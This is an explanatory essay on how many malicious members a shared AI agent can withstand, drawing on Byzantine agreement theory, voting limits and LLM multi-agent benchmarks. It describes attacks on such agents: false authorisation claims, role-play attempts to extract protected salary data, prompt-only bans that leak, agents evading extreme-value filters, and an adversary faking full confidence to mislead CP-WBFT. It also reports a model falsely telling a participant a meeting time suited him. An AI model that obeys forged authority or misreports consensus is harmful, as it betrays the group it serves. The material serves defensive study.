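# What fraction of malicious participants can a group-serving agent tolerate?

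## What is a group-serving agent, and what does tolerating malicious members mean?

A group-serving agent is an AI agent that combines input from several people and acts for all of them. Most AI assistants answer to one person at a time, but a group-serving agent sits in a shared channel or workspace, receives requests and facts from everybody there, and then acts once for the whole group, such as by booking a room, merging code or paying an invoice. Its members are the people or other agents whose input it uses. Some members may want the agent to fail, or to serve only them. The question is how many such members it can withstand before it stops doing what the others wanted it for.

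Computer scientists, statisticians and voting theorists have each answered versions of this question, mostly long before language models existed. Their answers range from just under half of participants to none. Much of the disagreement arises because the fields define "tolerate" differently.

One example is a housing co-operative of 31 members with a shared agent that gathers their views, sets a repair budget and carries out their decisions. Each member votes yes or no on repairing the roof this year, names one of ten contractors, and sends a budget figure in pounds. Members can also write to the agent at any time in ordinary language, with requests such as asking the plumber to come on Thursday, moving £2,000 out of the garden fund, or remembering that the boiler is under warranty until May. Anyone could check by hand how the agent counted the votes or sorted the figures, but not how a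 language model interpreted a month of messages.

### Agents that already serve groups

Products of this kind are already in use. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, a version of its Claude model that works inside the messaging service Slack and is still in public beta. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes one Claude per channel that interacts with everyone in it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, anyone in the channel can start a task, and anyone can redirect a running task by replying in its thread. The agent saves what it learns in public channels to a memory shared by the whole workspace, and anyone in a channel can correct or remove entries.

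Permissions also belong to the channel because, as Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains, no one person's permissions would be right every time when several people direct Claude. A member without access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it if an administrator has given the channel access.

OpenAI has tried more than one form. It piloted group chats that let up to 20 people share a conversation with ChatGPT (Axios, 2025, *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*). It later retired them, and nobody could start or join one after 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*). In September it launched ChatGPT Space, a workspace in which people and AI edit the same documents (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). It opened Space to Plus subscribers on 20 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its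 collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*). Slack launched Slack Code, which puts coding agents from several companies into channels where whole teams can watch and steer them (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*).

Letting everyone steer suits colleagues who trust one another. A co-operative with a feud about the roof is a harder customer.

### The formal picture

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, wrote down what an agent with many masters should be doing. Each user i has a utility function Uᵢ, which is a number for how well an action suits that user, an authority level, and a private context that others may not see unless the user shares it. The agent looks for the action a that maximises

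w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), with a restricted to a permitted set F.

Someone outside the agent sets the weights w. The set F imposes two hard rules. The agent may not favour a user with less authority over one with more when their requests clash, and it may not reveal private information to anyone the policy does not authorise. In the co-operative, every weight would presumably be 1, the treasurer would have authority over payments, and a member's rent arrears would be private.

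The sum doesn't specify how the agent learns each U. In practice the agent has to rely on what members tell it, so a malicious member can misreport. If every member scores every possible action and the agent adds up the scores with no upper limit on each, one member with any weight above zero can outweigh the other thirty by reporting a large enough number. Yang and colleagues fix the utilities and weights in advance for their tests and leave the problem of combining unknown preferences to future work. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves out much of the problem of malicious members.

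The chat format also makes it hard to tell group members apart. A chat model reads a conversation as messages with roles: one for the developer's instructions, one for the user, and one for the assistant. Because there is only one user role, when several people write, the software around the model pastes their words into one user message with a name in front of each. The model has to work out from the text who is speaking, and a member can type somebody else's name unless the software checks. Yang and colleagues sketch a native format in which every member has a separate role, but none of the interfaces they evaluated offered it. Training usually doesn't distinguish between people either, because it reduces human preferences to one reward.

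### What the Muses-Bench tests found

To see how models cope, Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of three tests, and ran 26 models through it.

In the instruction test, two to ten users with different authority levels send requests, some of which conflict. One score measures whether the model picks the right requests to follow. Another measures whether it carries them out, using simple automatic checks such as a word limit. In the access-control test, the model guards a secret, such as salary data, and is given an explicit list of who may see it. Outsiders ask for it plainly, claim false authorisation, plead urgency or use role-play. The privacy score counts the outsiders who got nothing, and the utility score counts the authorised users who got what they asked for. In the meeting test, the model must find a time that suits every required attendee, and in half of the 216 cases people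 reveal some of their constraints only when asked.

| Model | Picking requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

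GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, has the best average at 90.5, but it still fails one meeting in five. The 26 models do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the top ranking may have changed. Several models protect privacy less well as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, scores 99.7 on privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. Meetings are also harder to arrange for larger groups, which have up to 20 people.

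There is good evidence that the number of people causes the trouble in arranging meetings. Yang and colleagues reran the test on four models with the same constraints, but with a single organiser who spoke for everybody and answered from the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points. The evidence is weaker for conflicting instructions. Nearly every model does worse when requests conflict, but when the researchers gave models only the top-authority request, just GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B improved. GPT-5.2 did not change and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse, so something other than the conflict must explain those two models' low scores.

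In the access-control reruns, all four models served authorised users better when nobody else was in the conversation, GPT-5.2 by 39 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the presence of attackers makes models refuse people they should help. An attacker can therefore do harm without ever getting the secret. But the presence of legitimate users can also help protect the secret. GPT-5.2 leaked it in 32% of episodes when alone with an attacker, and in none when legitimate users were present.

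These tests measure whether a model follows a combining rule when someone has spelled it out, which is a more basic question than what fraction of malicious members it can tolerate. They don't establish that fraction because they don't gradually increase the number of attackers until the model fails, and because another language model played the users in the access-control and meeting tests.

### Is the agent a trusted collector?

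That matters because much of the theory depends on a trusted collector, a single party that receives every input and applies the combining rule faithfully. Members can still lie to the collector, but they gain nothing by telling different people different things, because all inputs go to the collector. The one-third limit of distributed computing arises when participants must agree among themselves without a trusted collector.

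A group-serving agent can be a trusted collector for the co-operative's votes and budget figures if ordinary code does the counting. With free text, it may not receive every input or apply the rule faithfully. When someone tags Claude partway into an existing Slack thread, Claude receives at most 50 messages, starting from the top, so it may miss the latest replies in a long argument. Anthropic advises users to restate anything critical. Inputs can also go missing from a shared memory that any member can edit. In one Muses-Bench meeting, the agent failed to apply the rule faithfully. A participant called Rupert wrote that he was free strictly at 11:00 or 14:00, but Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on 10:30 and told Rupert that the time worked for him too.

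### Malicious, mistaken and dissenting members

A group has n members, of whom f are malicious. In the co-operative, n is 31. A malicious member may send anything or nothing, and may coordinate with others to spoil or capture the outcome. The other members are honest, which means only that they report sincerely, so they may still be wrong or have unusual preferences.

Suppose three members each send the agent a budget figure of zero. The first is a saboteur who hopes the building will decay until a developer can buy it cheaply. The second has misread the surveyor's report and thinks the roof is sound. The third is a dissenter who knows the roof leaks but cannot afford a higher service charge. Because the three figures are identical, a rule that uses only the figures cannot discard the saboteur's and keep the other two. A rule that discards outliers therefore takes away the dissenter's say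 along with the saboteur's.

Mistaken members differ from malicious ones because independent errors tend to cancel out across a group, while malicious members can deliberately push the group in the same direction. More information can also correct a mistaken member, but not a dissenter, who has made no mistake.

A member who wants £60,000 but writes £90,000 to pull the result upwards is hardly a saboteur, but isn't sincere either. A cautious designer would count that member towards f. The agent cannot observe f, which is the designer's assumption about the worst case the agent should withstand.

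Members also send two kinds of content, which the agent should handle differently. An instruction expresses what a member wants ("hire the cheapest firm"). Information is what a member says is true ("the cheapest firm went bankrupt last year"). Information can be false, and the agent can sometimes check it against an outside record. The agent should judge an instruction by whether the member has the standing to give it, since an instruction is neither true nor false.

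Claude Tag has a version of this split. When Claude works on a task with one person's own connected accounts, Anthropic has designed it to take direction from that person and to treat other people's posts in the thread as information. This prevents the crudest attack, in which a bystander gives the agent orders, but it does less against a bystander who lies. An agent may treat "The treasurer has approved the higher quote" as information, but if it believes the claim, it will act as though it had received an order. The false authorisation claims in Muses-Bench work like this.

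### Three meanings of tolerance

"The agent tolerates f malicious members" can mean that the group still gets a decision, that the result moves only a bounded distance from what honest members reported, or that the agent takes no forbidden action. The number of malicious members the co-operative can tolerate can be different for each meaning.

The agent must first be able to reach a decision at all, and malicious members can prevent that without lying, by staying silent. Suppose the agent can close the roof vote only once 21 of the 31 members have answered. If ten malicious members stay silent, the 21 honest members are just enough. If eleven stay silent, the vote never closes.

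Suppose the agent sets the budget by taking the median of the figures its 31 members send, which is the sixteenth in order of size. Honest members all send figures between £40,000 and £90,000. If fifteen malicious members each send £10 million, the sixteenth figure from the bottom is still an honest one. With sixteen malicious members, the budget becomes £10 million, so the limit here is fifteen.

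Suppose the co-operative forbids payments to any firm outside a list approved by the general meeting, and the bank's software enforces the list whatever the agent requests. Even if all 31 members were malicious, the agent could not pay a firm that wasn't on the list. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) built this kind of barrier for Muses-Bench. Fixed code works out each user's permissions before the model runs, the model answers each user separately, and more fixed code scans every reply for protected text and replaces any reply containing it with a refusal. Across four models, privacy held under all the access-control attacks, and utility rose by 0.28 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ban written only in the model's prompt is much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such a ban in Muses-Bench, and by its last reply it had leaked something in 36% of episodes.

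Even a hard barrier covers only what somebody thought to put on the list, and its protection depends on who can change the list. If the treasurer can add a firm without asking anyone, one malicious treasurer can get around the barrier.

With twelve malicious members, the co-operative may never finish its roof vote, although its budget would stay within the honest range and no stranger would get paid. Improving one kind of tolerance can also weaken another. GPT-5.2 got a perfect privacy score but failed to serve almost two in five authorised users. Similarly, if the agent closes the vote at 11 replies, twenty silent members can no longer block it, but six malicious members who reply quickly can outvote the five honest members who also replied in time. With a quorum of 21, malicious members would need eleven votes to win.

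## Where does the one-third limit come from, and does it bind a single agent?

The best-known limit on malicious participants is just under one third. A group of n participants can tolerate f malicious ones only if n is at least 3f + 1, so the co-operative's 31 members could withstand ten. The figure comes from fault-tolerant computing. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked how a set of processors can agree on a value, such as the time, when some of them are faulty and nobody knows which. They proved that a set of three can't tolerate even one faulty processor, although people had generally assumed it could, according to Lamport's note on the paper.

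Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must all follow the same plan. They could choose a reasonable plan by majority vote if they all counted the same votes. The hard part is conveying one general's vote to all the others. Every loyal general must record the same vote for him, and if he is loyal, it must be the vote he sent. A traitor can try to prevent this by equivocation, sending conflicting messages to different recipients.

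### Three members and one liar

Suppose the co-operative has no agent, and three members, Ann, Bill and Carol, must settle the roof question by private phone calls. One of them may be malicious. Ann rings Bill and Carol to tell them her vote, and then those two ring each other to compare what they heard.

Ann tells Bill "yes", but Carol tells him that Ann told her "no". Carol may be lying, in which case Ann is honest and voted yes, so Bill must record yes. Or Ann may be lying, having told Bill "yes" and Carol "no", and Carol is reporting her call truthfully. Bill hears the same words in both cases, so whatever method he uses, he must record yes in both.

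Now suppose Ann is the liar. Carol heard "no" from Ann, and Bill tells her that Ann said "yes". Carol can't rule out that Ann is honest and Bill is lying, so she must record "no". Bill and Carol are both honest but have recorded different votes for Ann, which the method was supposed to prevent.

More phone calls don't help. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to the rigorous proof in the 1980 paper, which allows an unlimited number of rounds. In that proof, the liar always passes on what an honest participant would have passed on if someone else had been lying, so Bill and Carol can't tell who is lying however long the calls continue.

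Requiring only rough agreement doesn't help either. Suppose Bill and Carol had a method that kept the budget figures they recorded from Ann close to each other. Ann could use a very low figure to mean yes and a very high one to mean no. If Bill got a figure in between, he could ask Carol what she had concluded and copy her. That would solve the yes/no problem, which is impossible, so the method can't exist.

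The same trick extends the result to larger groups. If a method let 30 members withstand ten liars, Ann, Bill and Carol could use it by each playing the part of ten members. One liar among the three would play only ten of the 30, so the method would let the three withstand one liar, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no group of n members can withstand f liars when n is at most 3f. The co-operative has 31 members, one more than three times ten, so without an agent it can withstand ten malicious members but not eleven.

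Pease and colleagues also showed that 3f + 1 participants are enough. With four participants and one liar, each participant tells the others their vote, then repeats what they heard, and takes the majority of the three reports about each of the others. If the participant being reported on is honest, at least two of the three reports are right. If that participant is the liar, the other three are honest and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same result. With more liars, the method needs f + 1 rounds and the number of messages grows rapidly. For 31 members and ten liars, the 1982 version would send about two quadrillion messages in its last round to convey a single vote. Later protocols reach the same limit with a number of bits that grows only as the square of n (Dufay and Wattenhofer, 2026, *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*).

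### What signatures change

The argument holds only if Ann can tell Bill and Carol different things and they can misreport what she said. Neither lie would work if Ann had to announce her vote with both of them in the room.

Digital signatures let participants catch anyone who sends different votes to different people. A signature is a code that only the signer can produce and anyone can check. If Ann signs her vote, Carol can't show Bill a "no" that Ann never sent. If Ann signs a "yes" for Bill and a "no" for Carol, they discover it as soon as they compare, and both record a default vote for her. The method that Lamport and colleagues describe works for any number of traitors. Each recipient adds a signature to the message and sends it on. If there are at most f traitors, a message with f + 1 signatures has at least one honest signer, who has made sure that everyone gets it.

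So signatures remove the limit on conveying one member's vote consistently, but they don't guarantee that the group then makes a sensible decision. Dufay and Wattenhofer give the limits for agreeing on a common value as f < n/3 without signatures and f < n/2 with them. The limit of one half doesn't depend on how messages travel, so it matters for a single agent too.

### Late messages and missing links

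Signatures only help if participants compare the messages in time. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) studied networks that may delay messages without limit for an unknown period before delays become bounded. The one-third limit applies again in these networks, even with signatures.

Their proof is short. Put 30 members on three staircases, ten on each, and suppose that a method can withstand ten malicious members.

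- If everyone wants no and the south staircase is dead silent, the other twenty must eventually decide no without it. They can't wait forever for ten people who may never answer.
- If everyone wants yes and the north staircase is silent, the other twenty must eventually decide yes.
- Now let the north want no and the south want yes, while the middle staircase is malicious. The middle behaves towards the north as though everyone wanted no, and towards the south as though everyone wanted yes. Messages between north and south are slow, so the north decides no and the south decides yes before either hears from the other.

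Every message from the middle staircase carries a genuine signature, but both sides decide before they receive evidence that it sent them conflicting messages.

With 31 members, at most ten of them malicious, the method can require 21 supporters for any decision. Any two sets of 21 share at least eleven members, so two conflicting decisions could both pass only if at least one honest member supported both, which honest members don't do. Dwork and colleagues' protocols never let honest participants disagree, however slow the network is, but they guarantee a decision only once the network stabilizes. With f malicious participants and fewer than 3f + 1 in total, it's not worth trying, because *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) shows that a fixed answer, picked without asking anybody, would meet any requirement that such a group could meet.

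Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement*, studied protocols that must work on both prompt and slow networks without knowing which kind they are on. With signatures, the total number of participants must exceed twice the number of malicious participants tolerated on a prompt network plus the number tolerated on a slow one. The 31 members could therefore withstand twelve malicious participants on a prompt network and six on a slow one, or fifteen on a prompt network and none on a slow one.

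Some members may also be unable to reach one another directly. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result that, without signatures, f must then be less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. If half of the members relaying a message lie, the recipient gets as many false versions as true ones. To withstand ten liars, the connectivity must be at least 21, so every member needs at least 21 direct contacts. With signatures and prompt delivery, the honest members only need to be able to reach one another through other honest members.

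### An agent that hears everyone

The one-third limit doesn't bind a shared agent that is trusted to collect the votes. Ann sends her vote straight to the agent, so she can't tell Bill and Carol different things, and neither of them can misreport what she said. She could still send the agent "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday, but a rule that only the last vote before the deadline counts would resolve that.

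The limit of one half still binds a single agent. Suppose 30 members vote, 15 for yes and 15 for no, and up to 15 of them may be malicious. The answer should be yes if the yes voters are the honest ones, and no if the no voters are. The agent receives the same votes in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) uses this split to prove that n, the number of members, must exceed 2f, where f is the number who may be malicious, even with signatures. The proof doesn't depend on how the votes travel, so it also applies to an agent that collects every vote correctly.

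The 31-member co-operative can withstand fifteen malicious members in a simple majority vote, because the sixteen honest members win if they all want the same thing. A yes/no decision with a trusted collector therefore needs n ≥ 2f + 1.

Constantinescu and colleagues note that, for yes/no questions, this guarantee is equivalent to guaranteeing that at least one honest member backed the outcome. If none had, all the honest members would have backed the alternative, and it would have won.

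Having at least one honest backer is a weak guarantee, though. Suppose fifteen of the sixteen honest members want the roof repaired and one doesn't. If the fifteen malicious members side with the one, the repair loses by 16 votes to 15. Lamport and colleagues argue that a small number of traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That seems right when there are two traitors, but not when there are fifteen. A majority vote is guaranteed to follow the honest majority only if the honest margin is larger than f, the number of malicious members.

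*Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) turns this idea into a requirement that no rejected option lead the chosen one among honest participants by more than a fixed number. When a trusted collector counts a plurality vote with f malicious voters, that number is f, because they can close a gap of at most f.

### When one third comes back

The agent loses the benefit of being a trusted collector if it leaves the vote open until enough people have replied. It can't tell a slow honest member from a malicious one who will never answer, so it can't count on more than n − f replies. Up to f of those may be malicious, which leaves as few as n − 2f honest ones. The honest replies must outnumber the malicious ones, so n must again be at least 3f + 1.

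The quorum of 21 for the roof vote therefore withstands at most ten malicious members. Setting a deadline that honest members reliably meet raises that limit back to fifteen. A week's notice and a reminder are an easy way to protect against those five additional members.

A single agent is also a single point of failure. If somebody takes over the agent or the software around it, it doesn't matter how many members are honest. Engineers usually address this with replication, running several copies and taking the majority answer. But Lamport and colleagues point out that this works only if all the working copies start from the same input, and a faulty source can give different copies different values. Replication therefore lets a malicious member equivocate again, by sending "yes" to one copy and "no" to another.

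The copies then have to agree on what each member said. Without signatures, withstanding one bad copy takes four copies in total, and withstanding two takes seven. The one-third limit here applies to copies, not to members. The agent could still tolerate 15 malicious members out of 31 if its copies agreed on every vote by the deadline.

If all the copies instead read from one shared channel, they could still disagree about what a participant said. Lamport and colleagues considered the hardware version, in which all the processors read the same wire, and found that it fails because a faulty unit can send a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Copies of a language model could likewise interpret a vague sentence differently. One copy might read "I'd be fine with the roof if the price is right" as a yes and another as a no. Fixed ballot options avoid that problem, but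 copies of the same model could still all make the same mistake.

The one-third limit also returns if each member sends a personal agent to negotiate with the other members' agents. Nobody collects the votes, so the 31 agents face the same problem as the generals. They can withstand ten malicious agents, or fifteen if they sign their messages and the messages arrive promptly. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) relies on a consensus protocol of this kind for players who talk directly, one that requires the number of players to be more than three times the number who deviate. A well-designed protocol can achieve these figures, but language models left to negotiate in their own way often do worse.

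### More than two options

Even a perfect collector tolerates fewer malicious members when choosing one of ten contractors than when choosing yes or no. Suppose each of n members names one of m options, and f of the members are malicious. If the agent must always choose an option that at least one honest member named, n must exceed m × f.

To see why, suppose n is at most m × f. The members can then split into m camps of at most f people, each backing a different option. Whichever option the agent picks, it has at most f backers, who could all be malicious. No other way of counting the votes avoids this, because the votes alone don't show which camp is malicious.

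If n is greater than m × f, then by the pigeonhole principle some option must have at least f + 1 backers, at least one of whom is honest. The agent can therefore pick the option with the most votes.

| Options | Malicious members that 31 can withstand |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 31 or more | 0 |

The ten in the row for three options comes from dividing votes three ways, and it doesn't require any participant to tell different people different things. It is unrelated to the ten in the Byzantine generals problem.

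With ten contractors to choose from, the limit is three malicious members. Suppose there are four, and the 27 honest members split evenly over nine firms, giving each three votes. The four malicious members all vote for the tenth firm, which wins by four votes to three. If only three members are malicious, the 28 honest members must give at least one of the nine firms four or more votes, so the tenth firm loses.

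Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, found a similar dependence for processors that agree among themselves. If the decision must be some correct processor's input, the number of processors that must be correct depends on how many values are possible. Fitzi and Garay (2002), in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, call this problem strong consensus and give efficient protocols for it. A trusted collector doesn't need an elaborate protocol, but the number of correct participants it needs still depends on the number of possible values.

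These are worst cases, and honest members rarely split their votes so evenly. If twelve of them vote for the same firm, eleven malicious members can't install a firm that no honest member wanted. But the agent has to choose its rule before it sees the votes, and malicious members can wait for a decision that divides the honest members.

The agent could break the choice into yes/no questions, each of which tolerates fifteen malicious members, but the combined result may be something nobody wanted. *Communication games* points out that players can settle on one element of any finite set by running several yes/no votes in succession. Suppose the contractors are numbered from 1 to 10 and the members vote on each binary digit of the number. Ten members want contractor 3 (0011), ten want contractor 5 (0101) and eleven want contractor 6 (0110). The last three digits each get a majority for 1, and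 the first gets no votes for 1, so the co-operative hires contractor 7 (0111), even though every member is honest and none of them wanted that contractor.

### When the options are free text

An open question such as "what should we do with the garden?" has countless possible answers. If 31 members send 31 different proposals and the agent must adopt one, a single malicious member is enough to prevent any guarantee that the adopted proposal came from an honest member, because each proposal has only one backer, who might be the malicious one. Constantinescu and colleagues cite a general form of this result, that no protocol can guarantee choosing an honest participant's input when the set of possible inputs is large compared with the group.

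The agent could still promise to adopt the honest members' proposal if they all send the same one. It can keep this promise with up to fifteen malicious members, but the promise is nearly useless because people don't write identical paragraphs. Constantinescu and colleagues describe the same problem in devices that must agree on a room's temperature, where small measurement errors make the honest readings differ. A rule that protects only unanimous readings would then allow a temperature that a corrupted device made up.

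Numbers have an order, so a designer can ask for a result within the range of the honest figures. The median provides one with up to fifteen malicious members, even though the number of possible budgets is unlimited. Garden plans have no such order, and neither do contractors, since contractor 7 isn't a compromise between contractors 5 and 9.

A language model could sort the 31 garden proposals into three themes and count the proposals under each. This would tolerate ten malicious members, as a vote with three options does, only if the model sorts correctly. A malicious member can word a proposal so that it ends up under the wrong theme or changes what the themes are. A safer method would be to let the model draft a shortlist and have the members vote on it by name. The limit for three options then applies to the final vote, but it guarantees only that some honest member chose the winner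 from the shortlist, which means little if malicious members wrote all three entries.

### Letting the agent decline

The many-options limits all assume that the agent must choose something. If it may decline, it can require at least f + 1 members to back a proposal before acting on it. At most f members are malicious, so at least one backer is honest, however many proposals there are. For the garden, the agent could circulate all 31 texts and let members endorse the ones they like.

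Dufay and Wattenhofer use the same count in their protocol, where f + 1 signatures on a value prove that at least one honest party held it. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a matching form of validity called intrusion tolerance, under which the outcome is either an honest participant's input or a special symbol meaning no decision.

Requiring more votes than the malicious members can cast means giving up liveness, the guarantee that the group eventually reaches a decision. Suppose the designer allows for ten malicious members, so a contractor needs eleven votes. If the 21 honest members split evenly among three firms, each firm gets only seven honest votes. The ten malicious members can then abstain and leave the co-operative without a contractor, or add their votes to whichever of the three firms they like best and raise its total to seventeen. They still can't hire a fourth firm that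 no honest member named.

If each member names one option, the support rule is certain to produce a decision only when n exceeds m × f, the same condition as before. So with few enough options, the rule never prevents a decision. With more options, an agent that has to choose might pick an option that no honest member supports, while an agent that may decline will sometimes do nothing instead.

The designer still has to guess f. If the co-operative sets the threshold at four, four malicious members can approve anything. With a threshold of sixteen, fifteen malicious members can't approve anything alone, but they can block anything the sixteen honest members don't unanimously support. Raising the threshold to seventeen to guard against sixteen malicious members would be pointless, because the fifteen honest members could never reach it without malicious help.

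The agent can also help a saboteur by declining to act, for instance if the saboteur wants the roof to rot. The support rule therefore suits actions that can safely wait, such as paying a new firm or moving money out of the garden fund. For a burst pipe, the co-operative would do better to choose a default in advance, such as calling a particular plumber, which the agent carries out if no proposal gets enough support. Malicious members can trigger that default whenever they can block a decision, so the plumber should be one the honest members would be content to hire.

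## Do groups of language-model agents reach the agreement that theory allows?

A limit such as n ≥ 3f + 1 means that a method exists for honest participants to agree, but language models asked to agree as a group may not find it. This matters to the co-operative if each member sends a personal agent to negotiate, or if the shared agent consists of several models that confer before acting.

### Agreeing on a number

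Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a game. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if the honest agents all hold the same number and one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

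Without malicious agents, the group could agree after one round if every agent adopted the lowest number proposed, since they all see the same list. But Berdoz and colleagues gave the agents no such rule, and only told them to look at what most agents were proposing and help the group reach consensus. They ran 600 games with no malicious agents, using the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and only 41.6% succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. Success also fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16.

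Warning Qwen3-14B about malicious agents lowered its success rate even when there were none. It succeeded in 75.4% of games when its instructions didn't mention malicious agents and in 59.1% when they did.

The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, and ran 25 games at each setting. Success fell further, and even one malicious agent reduced it severely. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on a bad result, so they lost liveness.

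The rules of the game explain part of this. With three malicious agents among 11, stopping takes eight votes, so all eight honest agents must vote to stop if the malicious ones never do. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number to win, but a later line required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line could wait forever for a malicious agent to agree.

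The malicious agents were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem because they had to send everybody the same message. But the task was harder, because with 51 numbers to choose from, no method can guarantee that nine agents, one of them malicious, will settle on a number that an honest agent started with. That difficulty can't explain many of the failures, since so few games ended on an invalid number.

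Large groups can fail to coordinate even without an adversary. In *AgentsNet* (2025), networks of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents tried five coordination tasks, such as agreeing on a value or electing a leader, by messaging their neighbours. With 100 agents, success dropped to near zero on all five.

Groups can also agree too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 2,677 transcripts in which the group's decision process was flawed. In 1,913 of them, agents agreed on an answer without checking it, and in 834 they kept switching or splitting between answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may not last into the next.

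### Discarding the extremes

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, all using the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and increasing numbers of malicious ones. The honest agents only had to hold the same number after a fixed number of rounds. The 3f + 1 condition allows up to seven malicious agents in this setup, but with six, the honest agents didn't agree in any of 30 games, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

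The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus theory. Before an agent sees the proposals, ordinary code removes the f highest and the f lowest. Agreement rose to about 100%.

The filter seems to help agents agree even when none of them are malicious. When Anand and Pappas set f to six but included no malicious agents, agreement rose from six games in ten to ten in ten. Removing 12 of 15 numbers leaves only the middle three, which gives every agent much the same target. So some of the original failures were probably ordinary coordination problems, which a few lines of code could fix.

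More surprisingly, the filter kept working with more than seven malicious agents, because they didn't know about it and sent the extreme numbers that it removes. Their instructions were to push the number towards one extreme or the other, so that the honest agents would split. Suppose there are nine malicious agents, with five sending numbers near 50 and four sending numbers near 0. Removing the nine highest and nine lowest numbers takes out all nine malicious numbers and nine honest ones, and leaves six honest numbers from the middle.

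Anand and Pappas note that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. If malicious agents could also send different numbers to different agents, eight of them would be enough to prevent the honest agents from ever agreeing. For example, if eight honest agents hold 10 and seven hold 40, the malicious agents could send 10 to the first group and 40 to the second.

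- Each agent in the first group has sixteen 10s and seven 40s, counting its own number. After the filter removes eight from each end, seven 10s are left.
- Each agent in the second group has eight 10s and fifteen 40s. After the filter, seven 40s are left.

Neither group has a reason to change its number. With seven malicious agents this attack fails, because at least one group would still see the other's number after filtering. The theoretical limit is therefore exactly right for this filter, and the experiment exceeded it only because the malicious agents didn't use this attack.

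### The claim of 85.7%

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report a much higher tolerance. They found that groups of seven agents could still reach the right answer when six of the seven (85.7%) were "Byzantine". The 85.7% figure also appears in the abstract of the version published in 2026.

These Byzantine agents weren't malicious, though. Zheng and colleagues used a stronger model for the honest agent and a weaker one for the other six, for example GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave both models the same instructions to solve the problem. The weaker agents made mistakes, but they weren't told to lie or coordinate. An honest mistake can count as a Byzantine fault, but the one-third limit applies to the worst possible behaviour, so tolerating six mild faults among seven agents doesn't contradict it.

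The test was also small. Each task had ten questions, which the researchers chose because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones tended to get them wrong. Even so, in a first experiment with school maths problems, 44 of the 70 answers were right before the agents communicated. At most ten of those came from the honest agent, so the supposedly malicious agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right.

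Zheng and colleagues' method, CP-WBFT, weighs answers by confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties. They measured confidence in two ways. In one, each agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. In the other, a small classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right.

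The classifier did best. In its maths test, only the honest agent started with the right answers, but when all seven agents were connected to each other, they all ended with the right answer to every question. This is a good result for catching mistakes, but the defender has to read the activations of all seven models, and an attacker who runs their own model has no reason to allow that. Stated confidence needs no such access, but its results were less consistent. On ten safety questions, the accuracy of agents connected in a tree fell from 20% to 9%.

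### One confident liar

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an agent that lies about its confidence. Four GPT-5 agents, two GPT-4o agents and one adversary answered 30 commonsense questions. The adversary replied with a weaker model's old answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. When every agent could communicate with every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. Those averages include the adversary, which was always wrong. The six honest agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to 17%.

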